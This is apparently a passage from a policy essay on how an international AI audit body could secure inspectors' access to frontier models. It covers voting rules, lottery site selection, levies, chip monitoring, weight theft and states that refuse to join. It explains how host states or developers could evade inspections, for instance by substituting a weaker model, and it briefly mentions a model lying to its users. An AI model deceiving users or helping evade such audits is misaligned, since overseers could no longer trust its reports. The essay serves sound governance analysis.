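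The summit did not try to produce a treaty. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said the framework should help each country build its own ways of assessing risks, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Poorer countries would need a lot of help. By Gill's figures, low-income countries have six teams that respond to computer security incidents, compared with about 500 in high-income countries. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the framework.

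Other recent talks give little reason to expect quick agreement. In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly voted for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, and only five, including the United States and Russia, voted against. A month later in Geneva, governments agreed only to work on a possible accord by 2028, without promising that it would be binding. The Geneva talks run by consensus, so any one country can block a decision (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). If a new AI body also decided by consensus, a host state could block an inspection on its own.

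Some leaders at Bridgetown wanted to use their markets as leverage instead. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, argued that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before they can sell in a market, and said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said her government should be able to switch off access to a company's models in an emergency.

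Governments do not need Washington's permission to make inspectors' access a condition of sale, which makes this approach attractive to those that host no leading developers. Its strength depends on how much a company would lose by not selling in that market. The EU can probably insist on access to a model that developers want to sell to hundreds of millions of Europeans. Barbados could do so only together with many other countries. None of these governments could use a condition of sale to reach a model that its developer keeps for American customers or for its own staff.

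## Rules that could protect access for an AI audit body

Foreign inspectors would need an agreement accepted by the American government to examine a model that an American developer keeps for its own staff. Researchers, think tanks and the heads of AI companies have proposed several kinds of agreement since 2024. Much of this work is about how to check that promises are kept without revealing secrets. The cancelled raids of 1998 and the British dispute of September 2026 suggest that designers should worry just as much about who can quietly stop an inspection.

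### What the proposals say about access

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a standards body led by the United States. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* suggests that developers should at first share new models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, a model would have to pass its tests. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) compares the proposed body to FINRA, the industry-funded watchdog that polices Wall Street under federal supervision. While sharing is voluntary, a developer can block a review by not sending the model, and the government can block one by asking the developer to wait. Compulsory tests would remove the developer's choice but not the supervising government's influence.

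Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares rival plans from other company heads. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release. Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies, and use access to models and markets to make them comply. Under all three plans, the United States would be the main sponsor and host.

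In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield describes an international agency that would monitor how countries regulate their AI developers. A country without a certified regulatory system could not import the most advanced AI chips. The threat is credible because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers. But the plan builds on American export controls, so the United States would enforce the main penalty, and it would hardly cut off its own companies.

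The most demanding plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt work on AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first two members of its Executive Council. Anyone with the equivalent of more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, and the American and Chinese governments would each also do their own checks.

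*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a network of national AI safety institutes as the audit body, with the power to pause development if audits found unacceptable risks. Because these institutes belong to governments, a US agency would help judge any dispute over an American company.

Technical studies are fairly optimistic about what inspectors could check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that governments could probably verify many agreements without speculative technology, though some would require large investments. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) note that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. If so, losing access would be especially serious, because inspectors would have no technology to fall back on. Scher and Thiergart assume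 "substantial political will" and leave enforcement aside, which is reasonable in a technical report, but UNSCOM lost the political will it depended on.

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues distinguished three approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. These probably differ in how easily a government can interfere. A government can stop a human inspector by making a phone call or withholding a visa, but to stop a sensor it has to switch it off or block its transmissions. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (November 2026), Martin and Kelly argued that governments can constrain frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit, but even if that is right, someone still has to give the auditors access.

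The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* makes the case for using countries without frontier developers, such as Australia, as verifiers. A country that hosts such companies might go easy on them or use an inspection to study a rival's methods. Australia has no leading developer to favour, though the article concedes that Beijing would be unlikely to see it as neutral because of its alliance with Washington. Australia also has no leading models of its own to open to inspection, so it would depend on other governments for access.

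### A vote that stops an audit

Scher and colleagues propose a council with only two members, the United States and China, so inspectors' access would depend almost entirely on the choice between a green-light and a red-light rule. Under a green-light rule, both members would have to approve each inspection, so either could refuse one on its own territory. Under a red-light rule, both would have to agree to stop an inspection, so China could not block one at a Chinese site without American consent, which it would rarely get.

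Under a red-light rule this strong, a government could harass a rival by sending inspectors to its busiest laboratory every week, mainly to slow its work. A yearly limit on visits would reduce the disruption without giving anyone a veto. A larger council would do well to follow the Chemical Weapons Convention in requiring three quarters of its members to vote to stop an inspection, with the host state excluded from the vote.

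The audit body would also need to start inspections itself. If it had to wait for one government to accuse another, it might wait as long as the chemical weapons inspectors have. A voting rule would not protect an audit if the host state privately persuaded the body's head, or the developer, to drop it before anybody voted.

### Choosing sites by lottery

An AI audit body could choose which sites to inspect by lottery, drawing a fixed number each year from a list of data centres and laboratories. Because no official would choose the sites, a sponsoring state could not persuade the body's head to pick a less sensitive one, and nobody could accuse the head of singling out a company for political reasons.

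It could still try to cancel visits after the draw. Suppose the list has 40 sites and the body draws 8 at random each year. Each site then has a 20 per cent chance of a visit in any one year, and about a 67 per cent chance of at least one visit over five years (1 − 0.8⁵).

Suppose that a sponsor can get two visits a year cancelled and wants to protect one site. It waits for the draw and has the visit cancelled only if that site is drawn. The site's yearly chance of a visit drops from 20 per cent to zero, while the sponsor has to intervene only once every five years on average. In a year when it intervenes, the body still completes seven of its eight visits.

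With two cancellations, the sponsor can protect two sites completely. The chance that the draw includes neither site is (32 ÷ 40) × (31 ÷ 39), about 64 per cent, so in most years the sponsor does not need to cancel anything. Governments reading the body's annual report would see that six to eight of the eight visits took place and might conclude that the system was working well.

The best remedy is to allow postponements but no cancellations. A postponed visit would go ahead automatically within, say, 14 days, and nobody could postpone it twice. The site would still have a 20 per cent chance of a visit, but it would have more time to prepare. The body should also report which sites it was unable to inspect, because readers can learn very little about them from the total number of visits.

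Inspectors with good evidence about one laboratory would be frustrated if the lottery sent them elsewhere. The body could draw six sites by lottery and let its head choose the other two, so that inspectors could follow up a lead. In the example, each site's chance of being drawn would fall to 15 per cent. The head's two choices would still be open to political pressure, but a sponsor could not influence the other six.

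A lottery makes most sense for data centres. Belfield expects governance of frontier AI to focus on five to ten of the biggest companies, and a body could audit all of them every year. It could then use the lottery to choose which models and buildings to inspect, and on which dates. If it makes several draws a year, it should put a site back on the list after each visit, or the site's operators will know that they won't be inspected again that year.

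The draw covers only sites on the list. To find a secret data centre, inspectors would need to trace chips through the supply chain, study power consumption and hear from insiders. Scher and colleagues' plan includes these methods and challenge inspections.

### Access in the host state's own law

Britain's institute lost its early access to American models partly because it had no right to it. A treaty could create such a right, but a company's lawyers would probably follow domestic law if the two conflicted. The host state would therefore need a law, passed before the first audit, that requires developers to admit the inspectors and preserve records. The law should also exempt inspectors from any ban on showing a model to foreigners, like the one the Trump administration imposed on Anthropic earlier in 2026, and should not let the president refuse an inspection.

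Such a law would be hard to pass in the United States. After the November 2026 midterms, Wiblin reported in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats would have 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats. Overriding a veto by Trump, who opposes binding AI rules, would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin thinks supporters might make progress with narrower measures that already appeal to both parties, such as whistleblower protection. These would help an audit body but would not give it the right to enter buildings.

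In China, it is less clear whom the law should bind. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* lists many ministries and security agencies with an interest in AI, but says Beijing has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier models. Inspectors could easily spend months finding out which office had to approve their visit. The law would need to name one authority and require it to answer within a fixed time.

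A legislature can repeal a law, and courts may require a warrant. But repeal takes time and happens in public, so it is much harder to stop an audit that way than with a phone call.

The details of inspections could go in a separate document. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the specifics of inspections to agreements between each country and the IAEA. This would be sensible for technical limits that have to change quickly, but risky for the right of entry, since the most powerful states would probably negotiate the widest exceptions.

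Those technical limits also affect access. In the MIRI plan, the number of calculations used to train a model determines how closely inspectors watch it. According to research cited by Scher and colleagues, the number needed to reach the same ability falls to about a third each year. After three years, a training run could use one twenty-seventh as many calculations and produce an equally capable model. If lowering the limit required every government's consent, a host state could keep its newest laboratories off the inspection list by refusing.

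### A levy instead of yearly dues

A levy on developers or computing capacity would give the audit body income that did not depend on yearly decisions by governments. The levy could follow a published formula, so that a company paid the same however often the inspectors came and whatever they found. A levy on computing capacity would also fall mainly on large companies. Axios notes that the biggest developers already have the lawyers and technical staff to handle a complicated certification process, while start-ups would find it much harder.

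If operators paid in proportion to their computing capacity, most of the money would come from one country. The United States has roughly three quarters of the world's capacity in large clusters of AI chips, and China about 15 per cent, according to Epoch AI figures quoted in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). If the body cost a hypothetical $200 million a year, operators in the United States would pay about $150 million. The United States paid a far smaller share of the OPCW's budget when Mahley threatened that it would stop paying.

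An American government could order its companies to withhold the levy. One protection would be to collect it when a manufacturer sells a chip, before any dispute over a particular audit. This should be fairly easy to administer because there are few manufacturers. The body could also keep two years' expenses in reserve to give it time to finish its audits and look for other money, though it could not survive indefinitely without its largest source of income.

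People may also doubt that a body will be strict with the companies that fund it. This is a fair worry about any levy, and the formula only partly addresses it. Inspectors might still be lenient if they hope to work for those companies later at much higher pay. A waiting period before they could take such jobs would help, although it might deter the best candidates.

### The head and the staff

Bustani's dismissal is a good reason to write the removal rules before choosing a head. The head could serve a single term of six or seven years, and so wouldn't need to please governments to be reappointed. Members could dismiss the head only for a listed cause, such as corruption, leaking secrets or serious neglect, and only after an independent tribunal had confirmed the facts. A ruling 15 months after the dismissal, as in Bustani's case, comes too late, so the tribunal should have to decide within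 about two months and be able to reinstate the head.

Governments would object that a head who was leaking model weights could do enormous damage in two months. They should be able to suspend the head immediately, on full pay, while a deputy takes over. The members would have to choose the deputy in advance from a state that hosts no frontier developer. Otherwise a host state could suspend an inconvenient head and have someone more accommodating in charge for the two months it cared about.

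Finding independent staff would be harder than finding an independent head. Most people who know how to examine frontier models have worked for the companies that build them or for American, British or Chinese institutes. The body would have to pay its staff itself and put people from several countries on each team. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues compared inspections across arms control agreements and concluded that an institution's credibility matters when the parties are adversaries.

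Teams from two countries could run the same tests separately, so that neither had to trust the other's experts. Dong, writing for Tsinghua University in Beijing, also favours replicable tests by third parties. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong writes that the records of what a model did need not stay with its developer alone. If an American and a Chinese team reached the same result, either government would find it hard to dismiss. However, more people would see sensitive material, so most staff should see only test results, and a much smaller group should work near the model.

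### Monitoring that continues by default

Under a 1987 missile treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, according to Uppsala University (2026). The inspectors did not need permission for each truck, so either government would have had to break a long-running arrangement to stop them.

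An AI audit body could do the same with equipment. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. The operator would record the work its chips did, and inspectors would repeat a sample of it in a data centre that both sides trusted. If the records accounted for nearly all the chip time, too little would be left for a secret training run.

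Belfield describes a lighter method, in which an auditor sends coded queries to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use. Another option is to limit how fast a group of chips can exchange data with anything outside the group. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a group of 128 chips could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join thousands of others to train a model.

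Experts are less sure about power meters. The Lowy Institute reports early results suggesting that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish training from other work. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult if a government is disguising what its chips do, though temporary access to the code would help. Power meters might therefore help inspectors choose where to look, but their readings would be weak evidence that a data centre was following the rules.

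A more radical idea is to change which chips are made. *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, an interview in Nautilus, covers an October 2026 working paper that proposes a halt of perhaps ten years in making chips that can train new frontier models. Factories would instead make chips that run existing models but cannot train new ones efficiently. Inspectors would have less reason to visit a data centre that contained only these. But Scher and colleagues warn that the chips already in use would remain a risk, so inspectors would have to find them first.

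A host state can always unplug a sensor, so if one stops transmitting for more than a day or two without explanation, the agreement should treat this as a refusal of access and require the audit body to send a team automatically. Accidental faults would sometimes trigger unnecessary trips, but these would do much less harm than letting a government turn off the cameras for a month while engineers discuss repairs.

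### Publishing refusals and agreeing on penalties

The body could publish a short notice within 48 hours whenever someone refused or postponed an audit. The notice would give the date and name the state, the developer, and whoever had asked for the change. If a host state objected that this could reveal a secret project, the body could leave out the location and the type of model, but it should still disclose the refusal on time.

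Sponsors have usually preferred giving advice to refusing openly, and a notice of refusals would not record that advice. A second register, open to all member states, could record every message from a government about the timing or choice of an audit. Albright could still have telephoned Butler under this rule, but the French and Russian ambassadors would have known about the call. Officials might speak to inspectors privately instead, but the register would make that riskier because an inspector who failed to record the conversation could lose their job.

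A government can also put pressure on the developer, as the White House did in September 2026. Developers should have to report any official request to withhold a model from the audit body. A secrecy order could prevent such reports, so employees would need a protected way to tell inspectors that something was missing. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes whistleblower protection among its mechanisms and says that self-reporting cannot replace external oversight.

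Members should also agree in advance what happens if inspectors are refused access. A developer's certificate could lapse after ten days, and members would then stop their public agencies from buying the model. After 60 days they could ban its sale. The penalties would end when the inspectors got in.

Unlike a threat to act against a whole country, penalties of this kind fall on the model that inspectors could not see, and members can impose them without going to the UN Security Council. They also give sponsors less reason to hold inspectors back than the threat of war did in 1998. But they would have little effect on a developer that sold only at home, and a host state could retaliate with tariffs.

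### One audit from selection to report

Suppose the United States has joined such a body and passed the necessary law. On Monday, staff in a neutral country select an American developer's newest model by lot. They notify the developer and the American government on Tuesday, and a team of six arrives on Wednesday with visas issued the year before.

The American government could still interfere before the team arrived. An official on the body's staff might have told the developer about the draw, though this would give only a day's warning. More seriously, the government could declare that the model belonged to a military project. Most governments would insist on some exemption for military projects, and that exemption would be the easiest part of the agreement to abuse. A small panel of cleared experts from several states could partly address this by checking that the project is really military,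 without seeing the model.

Once inside, the inspectors must first confirm that they are testing the right model, because a developer could substitute a weaker one that passed every test. They compute a digital fingerprint of the weights and compare it with that of the model the company's staff use. The company could still hide a second, more capable model, so the inspectors also check training records and chip time.

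The inspectors then run their tests in a secure enclave, a protected part of the computer that runs only code both sides have approved. This lets them test the model without seeing its weights. Because the government must approve the code, it has another chance to delay by raising one security question after another. The sides could approve a standard testing program months earlier and keep the test questions secret until the day of the inspection, since a developer that knew them could train the model to pass.

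Inspectors would interview engineers without a manager or an official in the room. The host state could not easily use its own law to stop the interviews, but employees might worry about losing their jobs or being prosecuted for revealing secrets. Some would say very little, as Iraqi scientists did in 2003.

The team finishes on Friday and sends its results to a second group in another country, which checks the analysis. The developer and the government then have ten days to ask for the removal of technical secrets. They may also try to remove embarrassing findings, so an independent panel settles disagreements. On the eleventh day, every member state gets the report. If a passage is still in dispute, the body leaves it out for now and says so. The report also lists everything the inspectors asked for but did not get.

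Even a perfectly conducted audit might miss something dangerous. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. In a good report, inspectors would therefore state which tests they ran and what those tests could not have detected. Governments would then decide separately how to respond, and the host state would have as much influence over that decision as ever.

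### Theft of model weights

Stealing a frontier model requires only copying the file that contains its weights. The thief can then run the model without paying the enormous cost of training it, and can remove its safeguards. An inspectorate that leaked a model would cause the kind of harm it was supposed to prevent. Rules about votes or funding do not address this objection.

Developers are not well protected against theft now. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no company met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute, so none could reliably stop criminal syndicates or disloyal employees. Wiblin says it seems entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies. If so, a few inspectors might add little risk. But companies should fix their security, and once they do, foreign inspectors could become the easiest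 way to steal weights.

The audit body should never hold a copy of a model's weights. Its staff would work on the developer's premises, without phones or storage devices, and take away only test results that both sides had checked. A secure enclave would protect the model during the tests. Cryptography could play a larger part in future. Dong writes that it can already be used to prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about the weights or data.

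These protections are incomplete. MIRI warns that existing AI chips may not be secure against a well-resourced government, and inspectors who cannot see the weights may miss problems that closer study would reveal. One compromise is to begin with tests that keep the weights hidden and allow closer study only if the results are worrying. A few inspectors from states without frontier developers could then carry out that study under guard. The host state would still accept some risk, and could reasonably ask what it would get in return.

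### Espionage

Inspectors can learn valuable information without access to a model's weights. They may see how a developer arranges its chips, which training methods it has abandoned and when it plans to start its next big training run. Scher and colleagues admit that sensitive information could leak under their agreement.

War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. The article argues that each extra measure of assurance may expose something strategically valuable. Better analysis helps inspectors both detect cheating and infer secrets from the same data. If the parties respond by collecting less, opponents of the agreement will say that nobody can be sure the other side is complying.

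The usual proposal is to let inspectors check a short list of claims and see nothing else. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US &amp; China to pace AI* calls this structured transparency and would withhold weights, training data, customer data and test questions. For example, inspectors might learn that a data centre had not trained a model above the agreed size, without learning what it had done instead. A neutral data centre could process more sensitive records and return only a yes or no.

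This works better for simple quantities than for judgements about safety. It is hard to list in advance everything an inspector may need to see to find out why a model lied to its users. The body would have to begin with narrow questions and accept that it would miss some important ones.

Host states will also want to exclude inspectors they suspect of spying. It is reasonable to let them reject a few named people each year, but letting them reject everyone from a particular country, as Iraq did with Americans in 1997, would let them choose their own auditors. UNMOVIC's rule that states could give inspectors intelligence but receive none in return would suit an AI body too. It would need to be enforced with searches and criminal penalties, since a secret about training methods could be worth billions.

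### Legitimate security reviews

Washington had a partly sound security reason for reviewing models before Britain saw them, and a host state might have a similar reason to postpone an international audit. Outsiders could not always tell a real emergency from a pretext.

The agreement could give the host state 14 days to review a new model, after which the audit would begin automatically. The host could ask an independent panel for another 14 days but would have to justify the delay. If disclosing the model's flaws would be dangerous, inspectors could start inside the host's secure facility, where they would learn about the flaws but could not tell anyone outside until engineers had fixed them.

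The agreement should also give the audit body a minimum review period, perhaps three weeks, and delay the release if the host government uses up the time. Under Hassabis's voluntary system, a developer would share a model up to 30 days before release. If the host government's review took 25 of those days, an international body would have five. It could easily be consulted too late to change anything.

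A developer's staff may use a powerful model for months without customers knowing about it, so an audit tied to the launch would come too late for dangers that arise before release. The audit body should get access when training passes an agreed size or when the developer first deploys the model internally.

### Powerful states that refuse to join

All these rules depend on the main host states accepting them. The United States has firmly opposed international bodies governing AI, and stricter access rules would give it more to object to. A country that believes it is winning has a particular reason to refuse. War on the Rocks points out that if a large lead in AI brings a lasting advantage, the leader gains little from warning its rival. Monitoring becomes more attractive when neither side can be sure that a lead will last.

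In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A lead that short may not be worth protecting by every available means, but an American president could just as easily conclude that it left no time for inspections. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the agreement they propose does not exist.

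China would probably reject a body run by Washington. It has called for a global organisation open to all countries, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. The article also says it is unclear why foreign companies would submit to American approval. Access to the American market might persuade some of them, but not those that sell mainly in China.

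Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with agreements between governments and laboratories while laying the groundwork for a multilateral body. The Asia Society also expects several overlapping arrangements between the United States and China rather than a single treaty, and expects them to take at least one or two years to emerge. This gradual path is probably the most realistic, but the host state's own agency could end up controlling access. Once an American office sees every model first and decides what to pass on, it will have little reason to give up that position to an international body.

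Countries without frontier developers could write the rules now and hope that others join later. The Lowy Institute offers the test-ban treaty as a precedent. In 1996 a single state was blocking the text in negotiations that required consensus, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. The treaty eventually produced a useful monitoring network, but the General Assembly could not make the United States or China ratify it.

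Opinion in the host states may change. Almost 1,400 employees of leading AI laboratories signed a letter asking the American government to support international work on the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*. Wiblin says four in five Americans want their government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Neither group asked for foreign inspectors, and support might fall once opponents described what inspectors would see.

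In the meantime, willing governments can test the rules on themselves. Australia has 160 data centres, and the Lowy Institute suggests that some could volunteer to install monitoring equipment and admit researchers. A group of such countries could run a lottery, publish refusals and measure how often the sensors failed. They would learn little about the most capable models, but they could show the United States and China a working system, what its inspectors had seen and whether any secrets had leaked.
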